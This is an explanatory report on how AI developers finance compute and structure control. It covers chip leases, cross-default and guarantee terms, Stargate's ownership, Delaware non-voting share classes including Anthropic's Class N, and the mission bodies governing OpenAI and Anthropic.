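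If Anthropic defaults, the senior lenders are paid first from the sale of the equipment. Broadcom's promise to top up a low sale price protects only them. Broadcom estimates that it could owe up to $43bn once all the equipment is in place, though the amount falls as Anthropic pays rent. Instead of covering a loss on a sale, Broadcom can take over the lease. Under certain conditions, it can also sell the racks back to the original seller at a fixed price. A default could therefore leave a supplier in control of the equipment and free to favour another customer.

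The leases run for five years, which may be most of the chips' useful life. The chips' owner may therefore have little left to let when the leases end, whereas Hyperion's landlord can hope to let its buildings again after four years. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told *Fortune*, according to UA.News, that TPUs such as Anthropic's carry more re-leasing risk than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies can use them.

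Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, thinks lenders give too little weight to the resale value of AI chips. If he is right, lenders should eventually need fewer guarantees, and developers could borrow on looser terms. But Blackstone has lent billions on this assumption, and lenders have little experience of reselling large numbers of specialised chips at once. For now, a developer without a strong credit rating will probably need a supplier or cloud company to guarantee its leases.

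### Stargate and its undisclosed terms

OpenAI's Stargate venture has four owners: OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and MGX. They announced it in January 2025 with a goal of investing $500bn in US data centres by 2029. SoftBank leads the financing and OpenAI leads operations. Forge Global's *How to gain indirect exposure to the Stargate ecosystem* cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI and SoftBank would own 40% each and had initially committed $19bn, which probably means $19bn each. Oracle and MGX reportedly committed $7bn between them.

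If those reports are right, Oracle and MGX share the remaining 20%, but nobody has published how they divide it. The partners have also not disclosed how they structured their commitments. An outsider would need to know several other things to judge who controls the venture:

- whether votes follow ownership
- who appoints the directors and the manager of each site
- which decisions need SoftBank's agreement
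- what happens if OpenAI and SoftBank disagree
- whether the same terms apply at every site, including those abroad

If votes followed ownership, neither OpenAI nor SoftBank would have a majority alone, and Oracle and MGX could decide the outcome when the two disagreed. A separate agreement could produce a very different result. OpenAI's responsibility for operations does not prove that it controls the project, because a manager can run a site every day and still need the owners to approve its budget.

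Stargate also separates the developer from its investors less than Hyperion does. SoftBank and MGX own shares in both OpenAI and the venture. They could object to a delayed model as OpenAI shareholders and press the objection by withholding money for the next site. A developer that wants to keep these roles separate should prefer project investors who own no shares in it, or require those who do to appoint different people to deal with each company.

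### Who decides what

The table compares funds that buy voting shares in a developer with funds that own 80% of the hypothetical campus, with no special vetoes added in either case.

| Decision | Funds own shares in the developer | Funds own 80% of the campus | After an unresolved default at the campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siting | The developer's management and board | All the project company's owners, before they pay in | Nobody, because the site is already built |
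| Physical security | The developer | The developer inside the computer halls, and the building manager outside them | The lenders or a new owner |
| Chip use | The developer | The developer, within the limits of the lease | The next tenant |
| Training runs | The developer's management and board | The same, with no role for the funds | The developer, on machines elsewhere |
| Model release | The developer's management and board, whom voting shareholders can replace | The same, with no role for the funds | The developer, if it has enough machines left to serve customers |

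The campus owners have the most influence before construction begins. They can refuse to build in a country with weak security, but they can also insist on a cheap site that the developer considers unsafe. Their influence falls after they have paid in, because they then need the developer's rent.

The lease's most important terms cover how the developer may use the chips. Anthropic manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", Tom's Hardware notes, and does not publish how it divides capacity between training, research and customers. A developer needs this freedom to stop a training run and use the chips for safety testing. A lease that limited the site to "commercial AI services" could remove that freedom without mentioning safety. The invented project's lease should allow the developer to run any lawful computing or leave the chips idle, and should require it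 to report only what the building manager needs, such as expected power use.

### How the separation fails

Lease terms can make the developer's own business depend on what happens at the project company.

A parent guarantee does this directly. Two Anthropic subsidiaries signed the leases in the October chip deal, as Observer reports, but the parent company guaranteed the rent. If the subsidiaries failed to pay, the chips' owner could pursue the company that develops Claude. In the invented project, a full guarantee of a five-year lease would expose the developer to a claim of up to $30bn, while a guarantee limited to one year's rent would reduce that to $6bn. Lenders would probably charge more interest in return for the limit, and a developer with weak credit might not get it. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, according to thezvi.

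A developer can ask a richer company to guarantee the rent instead, but that company will want something in return. Dina's *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Google had agreed to cover up to $44bn of rent on data centres it does not own. In an earlier deal, Google backed $3.2bn of rent that the cloud company Fluidstack owed TeraWulf. In return it received warrants, which are rights to buy shares, for about 14% of TeraWulf, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*.

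Google's guarantee can also affect which chips Anthropic uses. In November 2026 Google agreed to back Anthropic's rent on a 401-megawatt TeraWulf campus in Kentucky, where the leases last 20 years and should bring in about $19bn. *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) examined the form of the agreement. For the first six years, Google cannot withdraw from a lease as long as its own TPU systems in the building can draw at least half the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment. If Anthropic replaced most of them with another company's chips, Google might be able to withdraw, leaving TeraWulf's lenders with less protection. The term does not directly affect safety, but it makes it harder for Anthropic to depend less on a supplier that is also a rival.

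Under a cross-default clause, a default on one lease or loan also counts as a default on another. Suppose the invented developer rented three identical campuses, each with five years left on its lease, and disputed one quarterly payment of $1.5bn at one of them. If all the leases had cross-default clauses and made the remaining rent due at once on default, the developer could face a demand for $90bn. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports Anthropic's warning that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease obligations due immediately, while restricting its use of the $42bn Broadcom facility that it might need to pay them.

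A developer should try to keep each lease separate. If lenders refuse, it can ask that a default at one site affect the others only after a court or arbitrator confirms the default. This would give the developer time to pay or settle the dispute.

Landlords need to enter their buildings to inspect them, make repairs and show them to buyers. This creates a security risk because the machines hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. Meta reduces the risk at Hyperion by managing the property itself. In the invented project, the infrastructure fund manages the building, so the lease should give the developer sole control of the computer halls and require it to escort every visitor. The fund's staff can maintain the power supply and cooling plant without access to the machines.

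Repossession is more dangerous because strangers may take the machines away. The lease and the loans should state that model weights are never part of the lenders' security. They should also give the developer time to erase its data before anyone removes equipment or lets in a new tenant. Like other limits on the landlord, these terms must bind later owners, and they must also bind any lender that takes over the site. Encrypting the weights with keys only the developer holds gives some protection if the developer suddenly loses access.

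The remaining problem is a lease that the developer cannot leave. CNA reported that about 80% of the $518bn in Anthropic's September draft was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) argues that long leases and the debt behind them make it harder for AI companies to slow down, because a slowdown could disrupt loan repayments, chip orders and construction. This argument is strongest for a slowdown long enough to reduce the developer's revenue and put its ability to pay rent in doubt. But even in a short pause, the developer's managers may feel pressure to recover the cost of expensive machines, whether or not investors contact them.

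A contract that is easy for the developer to leave can be risky, because the supplier may be able to leave easily too. SpaceX and Anthropic can each end their contracts with the other on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, put the two agreements at about $3.1bn a month at full delivery, so SpaceX could cut off a large amount of computing quickly. Anthropic's planned replacements are less certain than its fixed commitments. It listed $213.8bn of other arrangements that either can be terminated or depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals. It expected to spend only $4.3bn of this by the end of September 2027.

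A developer should therefore ask for an exit that only it can use. In the invented project, it could have the right to leave after five years and give the lenders a guarantee like Meta's. By then the $18bn borrowed against the chips should be repaid, leaving at most $10bn of debt on buildings and power equipment that cost $17bn. If the developer promised to cover any shortfall on that $10bn, the lenders could let it leave without expecting a loss. The funds would still bear the risk that nobody wanted the site, and they would ask for higher rent in return. Each extra percentage point of annual return on their $9.6bn would cost the developer about $96m a year, or 1.6% of the rent.

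## Issuing shares that carry no vote

A project company keeps many investors out of the developer itself, but most large developers also sell their own shares. They can do so without giving the buyers votes. The holder of a non-voting share gains if the next model sells well, but cannot vote for the directors who decide when to release it.

The state where a company is incorporated sets the rules for its shares. For Anthropic and most other large US companies, that state is Delaware.

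### Creating a non-voting class in Delaware

Section 151 of Delaware's corporation law lets a company issue classes of shares with "full or limited, or no voting powers". The company must write the limits into its charter, the founding document it files with the state. If the charter doesn't address voting, every share gets one vote, so leaving out the voting clause creates ordinary voting shares.

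A company that already has shareholders usually takes four steps:

1. The board approves an amendment to the charter. It names the new class, fixes how many shares the company may issue, removes their votes and sets the terms for dividends and conversion.
2. The existing voting shareholders approve the amendment, normally by a majority of all the votes that exist.
3. The company files the amendment with Delaware's Secretary of State.
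4. The board sets a price and sells the shares.

A charter can also let the board create new classes of shares without a shareholder vote. This saves time when a funding round is moving quickly, but a later board could use the same power to create voting shares for a new investor. A developer that gives its board this power should limit it to non-voting classes.

Section 151 also lets a share's rights depend on an outside event, including a decision by a named person or body. A charter could therefore give a non-voting share a vote only after a body that protects the company's stated purpose, such as a trust, confirms that the share's buyer is independent of the seller.

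### What the holder keeps

Non-voting shareholders usually receive the same dividend per share as everyone else. They can resell their shares unless the charter or a contract restricts sales, and they can sue directors who break their legal duties, for example by approving a deal that enriches them.

Holders of non-voting shares can also ask to see some of the company's records, because Delaware gives this right to any shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Since 2025 the law has mostly limited the right to formal documents, including board minutes and papers prepared for directors. Those papers may discuss a delayed release or a security weakness, and a cloud company that sells its own AI models could profit from reading them. The developer should insist on confidentiality terms before it hands anything over.

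Non-voting shareholders do vote on a few changes to the charter. Section 242(b)(2), in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, gives each class a separate vote on an amendment that would do any of three things:

- raise or lower the number of shares the company may issue in that class
- change the shares' par value, a nominal amount with little practical importance today
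- alter the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of the class in a way that harms it

Non-voting shareholders' power over the number of shares in their class can obstruct later fundraising. Suppose a developer has issued all the non-voting shares its charter permits and wants to sell more to pay for a new campus. The existing non-voting holders could refuse, or demand something in return for agreeing. Delaware lets a company avoid this by stating in its charter that the ordinary voting shareholders decide the number. This clause is easiest to add before the company issues any shares of the class, because adding it later requires the consent of the holders who would lose that power.

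### The Fox and Snap ruling

The Delaware Supreme Court considered what counts as a class's "powers, preferences, or special rights" in a case about Fox, the broadcaster, and Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Both have publicly traded shares without votes. In 2022 both changed their charters so that shareholders could no longer claim damages from officers for carelessness. Only voting shareholders approved the changes. Non-voting shareholders sued, arguing that the power to sue was one of their shares' powers, so they should have had a separate vote.

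Holders of nonvoting shares in Fox and Snap lost their claim that removing their right to sue officers required a class vote. Seitz (2024), in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*, explained that the class vote protects only rights the charter gives to a class as such, including those that Delaware law adds to every charter by default. The right to sue officers is not one of these because it comes with owning any share.

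The court relied on two older cases. In 1942 it allowed a company to increase the number of shares that ranked ahead of the common shares, without a separate vote by the common shareholders. In 1993 a lower court allowed a company to issue new shares that sharply reduced the common shareholders' voting power. In both cases, the shareholders were worse off, but the terms of their own shares had not changed.

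The lower court in the Fox and Snap case saw merit in the shareholders' reading of the word "powers" but followed these precedents, which the shareholders did not ask the Supreme Court to overrule. The shareholders also did not ask the lower court to consider whether the amendments were unfair, so a shareholder might still challenge a more abusive amendment on that ground.

Under the ruling, an AI developer's non-voting investors probably cannot block an amendment that strengthens a mission body's powers, or one that abolishes the body. Investors who bought the shares partly because of the company's safety commitments have no class vote to defend those commitments unless the charter grants one.

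A merger can avoid even the narrow class vote. Delaware courts have long held that a merger may change or remove the rights of a class without its separate consent, unless the charter extends the class vote to mergers. Non-voting investors may reasonably ask for that extension. The developer can agree to it for mergers that would change the terms of those investors' shares, without giving them a veto over every merger.

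### Anthropic's Class N

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and only Class A and Class N carry an economic stake. NDTV Profit describes Class N as intended mainly for strategic partners, companies that also do business with Anthropic. Class N holders have no general vote, except where the law requires one. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share, with one vote, when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

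The $26bn that seven technology companies invested alongside Anthropic's November listing all went into Class N. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* lists the amounts:

| Buyer | Amount |
|---|---|
| Google | $10bn |
| Nvidia | $10bn |
| AMD | $2.5bn |
| Broadcom | $1bn |
| Micron | $1bn |
| Microsoft | $1bn |
| TSMC | $0.5bn |

The seven companies paid the same price per share as the public, which SmartAsset puts at $83, so their $26bn bought about 313 million shares, or 2.4% of the company. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*, Google's $10bn counted towards an investment it had already promised, so it was not all new money.

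Amazon and Google own much more than the new buyers. In its last filing before setting the price, Anthropic expected Amazon to hold 14.7% of its total shares and Google 13.7%, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports. Together they would hold 28.4%, all in Class N shares. Anthropic then raised the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million. If all the extra shares were new, Amazon's stake at listing was closer to 14.6% and Google's to 13.5%. The calculations below use the figures from the filing.

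NDTV Profit reports that Amazon has neither a director nor an observer on Anthropic's board and that its stake is capped at 12%. Amazon's 14.7% ownership is above that figure, probably because the two percentages are measured against different totals.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon holds 1.92 billion Class N shares. If these are 14.7% of the total, Anthropic has about 13.1 billion shares. A 12% cap on that total would allow Amazon only 1.57 billion. The cap must therefore apply to a larger total or exclude some of Amazon's shares.

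The more likely explanation is a larger total share count. Companies often use a "fully diluted" count, which includes shares that employees' options and investors' convertible notes could create later. Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO* estimates Anthropic's fully diluted total at about 16.9 billion shares, based on its October filing. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are 11.4% of that, just below the cap. This is an inference from the numbers, which the cap's definition in Amazon's agreement with Anthropic could confirm or refute.

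| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 12% | The most that Amazon may own under its contract, probably as a share of a fully diluted total |
| 14.7% | Amazon's 1.92 billion shares as a share of all those in existence after the listing |
| 23.8% | What Amazon would own if it exchanged all its convertible notes for shares, about 3.48 billion in total |

The gap between 14.7% and 23.8% is about 1.56 billion shares, which were worth about $130bn at the listing price. Amazon still holds notes instead of these shares, but it already gains or loses on the shares as Anthropic's value changes. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon "has elected not to waive" the cap, which implies that it could have. A cap that the investor can waive may help it with its accounts or regulators, but does little to protect the developer. Google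 has a similar cap of 14.99%, which it has not reached.

Amazon owns 33.9% of Class N and Google 31.6%. If they voted together, they would control any separate vote of the class. They could use this to block the sale of more Class N shares unless Anthropic's charter leaves that decision to its ordinary voters. If Amazon exchanged all its notes, it would hold about 48% of the class.

### How missing votes change everyone else's share

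When some investors have no vote, every remaining vote counts for more. If Amazon's and Google's 28.4% were Anthropic's only non-voting shares, Class A would make up the other 71.6% of the equity. An investor with 1% of the equity, all in Class A, would then own about 1.4% of that class (1 ÷ 0.716).

But the founders' special share, called Class F, leaves Class A with 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The investor's 1.4% of Class A therefore carries about 0.7% of the votes on those matters.

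The true figure is higher because Amazon and Google are not the only holders of Class N. If Amazon's 14.7% of all shares is 33.9% of Class N, then Class N makes up about 43% of the equity and Class A only about 57%. Google's figures give the same result.

| Situation | Class A as a share of equity | What 1% of the equity is worth in Class A | Share of general votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every investor holds Class A | 100% | 1.0% | 0.50% |
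| Only Amazon and Google hold Class N | 71.6% | 1.4% | 0.70% |
| Class N as it stands after the listing | 56.6% | 1.8% | 0.88% |
| Amazon then sells its whole stake to unaffiliated buyers | 71.3% | 1.4% | 0.70% |

A company without a founders' share would have to be more careful. If 43% of its equity had no vote, an investor with only 29% of the equity, all in voting shares, would have a majority of the votes. Before selling non-voting shares, a developer should therefore check who will hold the most votes afterwards.

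Anthropic's founders keep their majority with or without Class N, so removing Amazon's and Google's votes has a limited effect. If the two companies held Class A shares instead, they would have about 17% of the general votes, and the founders could still outvote them by voting together. Class N would matter much more if the founders' share ever lost its votes, because with Class A shares Amazon and Google would then hold about a third of all votes between them.

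### Votes that return when the shares are sold

Amazon's non-voting shares would convert to voting Class A shares when sold. If Amazon sold its whole stake, the buyers would own about 21% of the enlarged Class A and have about 10% of the general votes. Those votes would give little power to thousands of small investors, but a single fund that bought the whole stake would become the largest voting shareholder outside the founders' company, unless another investor already held more.

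Amazon must hold its shares for six months to a year after the listing. Once Amazon can sell, Anthropic will need to know who is buying. This is a practical concern because the estate of the failed crypto exchange FTX has already resold a large block of Anthropic shares.

The same problem could arise in the invented $40bn project, where the Canadian pension fund holds $1.6bn of non-voting shares in the project company and the sovereign fund has 31% of the votes. Suppose the pension fund's shares convert into voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, and the sovereign fund buys them. All $12bn of equity would then carry votes, and the sovereign fund would hold $4.8bn of it, or 40%, and regain its accidental veto. The developer's share of the votes would fall from 23% to 20%, although it had sold nothing.

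US bank regulation offers a better model. The Federal Reserve, which supervises companies that own banks, lets investors hold non-voting shares that gain votes only when sold in certain ways. The main ones are a wide public offering and sales in which no buyer receives 2% or more of a class of voting shares. A sale to someone who already controls the company also qualifies. Investors can still sell their shares, but they cannot transfer a large block of votes to a buyer who doesn't already have control.

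An AI developer could copy the 2% limit. Amazon would then need at least eleven separate buyers to sell its whole stake with votes attached. It could still sell the stake to one buyer, but the shares would stay in Class N. However, a large non-voting block would probably sell for less, so Amazon might ask for better terms elsewhere.

### What investors pay for votes

Researchers can measure the price of a vote when a company has two traded classes of shares that differ mainly in their votes. *The Market Value of Control in Publicly-Traded Corporations* (Lease, McConnell and Mikkelson, 1983) studied 30 US companies between 1940 and 1978. Among the 26 without voting preferred shares, which complicate the comparison, the class with more votes cost about 5% more on average. *What Determines the Value of Corporate Votes?* (Zingales, 1995) found an average gap of about 10% among 94 US companies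 in the 1980s. Zingales argued that votes are valuable mainly when they might decide a contest for control.

The price also depends on how well the law protects shareholders. Nenova's *The Value of Corporate Voting Rights and Control* (2003), which covers 661 companies in 18 countries, estimated that a controlling block of votes was worth about 2% of a company's value in the United States but nearly 30% in Italy. Differences in law, enforcement and company charters explained about two thirds of the variation between countries.

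Google is a closer comparison for Anthropic, because its founders already held a majority of the votes when it issued non-voting shares in 2014. To settle a lawsuit, Google had promised to compensate holders of those shares if they traded more than 1% below the voting shares on average in the first year. The discount exceeded 1%, and Google paid about $522m. Some investors were evidently willing to pay more for voting shares even though they could not outvote the founders, though ease of trading may also have affected the price.

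Snap's often-cited 2017 listing is weaker evidence. Snap sold only non-voting shares to the public, at $17 each, and raised about $3.4bn. The price rose 44% on the first day and fell below $17 within five months. Snap had no traded voting shares for comparison, so these price changes can't be used to estimate what a vote would have been worth. That July, S&P Dow Jones Indices barred new companies with several share classes from the S&P 500, so Snap could not count on funds that track the index to buy its shares. S&P dropped the ban in 2023.

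Evidence on how companies with unequal votes perform is mixed. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick found that US companies were worth less where insiders had more votes, and worth more where insiders had a larger economic stake. The result was less certain once they allowed for the possibility that founders of certain kinds of company are more likely to choose unequal votes. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that companies with unequal votes were worth more than similar companies soon after listing, but that the advantage faded as they aged. Neither study measured safety, and a company might reasonably accept a lower share price in exchange for being able to pause.

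Buyers of Anthropic's Class N shares got no discount for giving up their votes. They had less reason to demand one than buyers of permanently non-voting shares, because they can sell at the Class A price and would have little power even if they held Class A shares. Most also supply Anthropic and may gain from its growth in other ways.

A developer whose non-voting shares never convert should expect to sell them at a discount, but the discount may be affordable. If Anthropic had sold the $26bn of shares at 10% below the public price, it would have had to issue about 35 million more, worth about $2.9bn, or roughly 0.25% of the company.

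### Common faults

The worst fault in a non-voting share is letting the holder convert it into a voting share at any time. Suppose an investor owns 60% of a developer's equity in non-voting shares and the founders own 40% in voting shares. If the investor can convert with a day's notice, it can have a majority of the votes before the next shareholder meeting. It may not need to convert to influence the directors, because they know it could replace them.

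A safety decision could trigger some of the clauses that give votes to non-voting shares. Preferred shares, which rank ahead of common shares for dividends, often gain votes if the company misses several dividend payments. If a developer stopped paying dividends because of a long pause in development, the investors losing most from the pause would gain votes. Missed revenue targets and delayed product launches are equally bad triggers.

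A side letter, which is a contract between the company and one investor, can restore the power that the charter removed. It may give the investor a board observer, early access to technical information or a veto over the budget. Since August 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to promise a shareholder that it will not take certain actions without that shareholder's approval, but the promise is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter. A developer can therefore block investor vetoes over safety-relevant decisions by stating in its charter that no contract may grant them.

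Terms granted in one side letter can also spread to other investors, because investors often ask for a clause that gives them any better term another investor receives later. If ten investors have such a clause and an eleventh later receives access to confidential safety information, all ten could get the same access.

Developers also forget to limit how many non-voting shares one investor can hold. A large holder may control any separate vote held by its share class, and selling its shares may create many new votes if they convert to voting shares on sale. It can also threaten to sell suddenly and lower the share price just when the company needs to raise money.

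### Drafting checklist

1. State in the charter that the class has no vote except where the law requires one. List those cases, so that nobody later claims a wider right.
2. Let the company's ordinary voters change the number of non-voting shares, and include this clause before issuing any.
3. Allow conversion only after a sale, and never at the holder's choice or because of missed revenue, a missed dividend or a delayed release.
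4. Define an "unaffiliated" buyer strictly. Exclude anyone who has agreed to vote as the seller wishes, or who bought the shares with the seller's money.
5. Limit how many votes any one buyer can gain through conversion, and include the shares it already owns.
6. Cap each investor's total stake. Count shares, convertible notes and rights to buy shares, including those held by related companies, and state which total the percentage refers to.
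7. Give the power to waive the cap to the mission body or the independent directors, and require them to publish any waiver.
8. Ban side letters that restore votes, vetoes or access to sensitive technical information. Require each investor to disclose all its agreements with the company and with other shareholders.
9. Calculate everyone's voting power at the time of sale, after all notes convert, and after the largest non-voting holder sells to a single buyer.

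## Deciding who holds the votes that investors give up

When investors give up their votes, each remaining vote counts for more. A developer that limits its investors therefore also has to decide who should have that power instead, and who can take it back if the new holders misuse it.

Large AI developers have made different choices about who controls them. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. A charitable foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Anthropic divides power between its founders and a trust. The foundation and the trust are mission bodies, meaning that they have power over a company's board and exist to protect a stated purpose rather than investors' returns.

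### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic and the main OpenAI company are both public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

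Public benefit corporation status mainly protects directors who choose caution. Shareholders of an ordinary Delaware company can sue directors who sacrifice profit purely for the public's sake. Directors of a public benefit corporation meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. A board that delays a profitable model for safety reasons should pass that test easily. But a board that releases the model early could probably pass it too, because it must also weigh shareholders' returns.

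Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, even though it exists partly for the public's benefit. They need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2m if that is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, $2m bought about 24,100 shares, while 2% of the company would have cost about $22bn. Listing therefore made it much easier for investors to sue, but they may well think the company is too cautious. Anthropic's trust probably cannot sue, since it holds a single share with no economic rights.

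Outsiders also learn less about a public benefit corporation than about a charity. Anthropic does not have to make the yearly public filings that the US tax authority requires of nonprofits (Willison, 2026). Delaware requires only a statement to shareholders, at least every two years, on how the company has pursued its public benefit. As a listed company, Anthropic must publish much more, but mostly about its finances and risks.

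A company can also change its stated benefit. Willison found that Anthropic's 2021 charter promised to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions used different wording. Since 2020, Delaware has let companies drop public benefit status altogether by an ordinary majority of votes, unless the charter requires a larger majority. xAI started as a benefit corporation under Nevada's similar law and had given up the status by May 2024.

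The Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) argued just before the listing that pressure for profits would test Anthropic's commitment, and that the company's filing left it "wiggle room". The law allows any public benefit corporation this latitude, and how the directors use it depends largely on who appoints them.

### Founder control at SpaceX

Founders usually keep control through supervoting shares, which carry more votes than their economic stake alone would justify, commonly ten per share. A founder who owned 10% of a company in ten-vote shares would have about 53% of the votes if everyone else held one-vote shares.

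SpaceX, which has no mission body, listed its shares in June 2026. The listing concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A founder with that power can pause training or hold back a model without fearing that investors will replace the board. He can also ignore everyone who thinks a model is too dangerous to release. The company's safety decisions then depend on his judgement, and eventually on the judgement of whoever inherits or buys his shares.

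Investors sometimes want more caution than a founder does. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, but the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18bn to resolve concerns about the issue, The Straits Times reports. The shareholders could not have won a vote without Zuckerberg's support, though they might have lost even if he had not held a majority.

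Founder control is simple to set up and hard for investors to undo. It suits a developer whose investors are the main threat to safety, but only while the founder remains careful.

### OpenAI and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit company to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled that company and chose its own successors. Investors had no vote on who sat on the board.

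On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13bn, had no board seat and heard the news shortly before the public did. Three days later it offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many owned stakes in the company and were waiting to sell some in a deal that valued it at about $86bn.

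The directors gave in on 21 November and agreed to Altman's return as chief executive. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and he regained his board seat the following March.

Nobody had the legal power to overrule OpenAI's directors, but nobody needed it because staff could leave and a partner with money and computing was ready to employ them. A note in the *Harvard Law Review* calls employees who are paid in shares "superstakeholders" and argues that they will care more about profit than about a social mission. The events at OpenAI fit that argument, although many staff may have acted because they trusted Altman more than the board.

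It is less clear what the 2023 dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive shows about safety decisions. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, believe that the directors acted at least partly to protect OpenAI's safety mission. But after the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board, the board announced in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. If the board's account is right, nobody has yet seen what would happen if OpenAI's board blocked the release of a dangerous model. Staff might accept a delay more readily than the sudden loss of a chief executive, especially if the board explained its reasons, which the 2023 directors barely did.

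### The 2025 terms

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the equity in a new public benefit corporation. Because the Foundation is a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the change in court. They agreed not to, on terms that include the following:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
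- The Foundation's safety committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop it from releasing a model.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not take investors' returns into account.
- The chair of the safety committee cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and receive the same information.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must not sit on the company's board.

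The third term is stricter than public benefit law, which would require the directors to weigh investors' returns in every decision. The safety committee also lets the Foundation stop a single release without dismissing anyone, which the 2023 board could not do in practice.

Two state attorneys general have an interest in seeing that OpenAI keeps to these terms, but no public official has a comparable role at Anthropic. Attorneys general have many other duties and may not learn of a weak safety review until long after the release. They are also elected, and their successors may care less about the terms.

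The weak point is who sits on each board. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune that Altman had selected the current board and that nearly every Foundation director was also a director of the company. A director who has approved a release on one board is unlikely to block it on the other. The attorneys general required only two people to sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, which is too few to outvote the rest.

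The Foundation also has money at stake. If the company's value fell after a long pause, the Foundation would have less to spend on its charitable work. Its directors may not let this affect a safety decision, but the temptation is greater than it would be for a body with no economic stake, such as the trust at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's Trust and founders

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's five share classes with the arrangements at other founder-led companies and at the New York Times. The Times is the closest model for Anthropic's mission body because a family trust controls the shares that elect about 70% of the newspaper's directors, and public shareholders elect the rest.

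The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Anthropic's single Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their own successors. They include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined them in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety. The trustees named here are eminent, but none of them became known through AI safety research.

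The founders' 50.1% of general votes comes from the Class F share, which is held by Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven of the founders. General votes include the election of the other three directors. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, Class F carries a fixed proportion of general votes, not a fixed number. If Anthropic issues a billion more Class A shares, Class F still has 50.1%. Unlike ordinary supervoting shares, Class F does not lose voting weight when a founder sells stock or the company issues more.

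The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often described as a co-founder, is not a member. Each member has one vote and a majority decides, so any four control the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot control it alone.

The seven founders also own ordinary Class A shares. Financial Express lists their combined holding as about 1.7 billion shares on 30 September 2026, including some share options. That is roughly 23% of Class A. It adds about 11 percentage points to their share of the votes, bringing the total to nearly 62% when they all agree.

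If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, provided enough Class A holders take part. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three against three. If 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes also count in favour, and the proposal passes. A deadlock among the founders would therefore let the Class A shareholders decide, and investors own most of the Class A shares.

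| Decision | While Class F exists | After Class F ends |
|---|---|---|
| Electing four directors | The Trust | The Trust |
| Electing three directors | Any four founders | Class A shareholders |
| Shareholder proposals and most other general votes | Any four founders | Class A shareholders |
| Dismissing the chief executive, pausing training or delaying a release | The board | The board |

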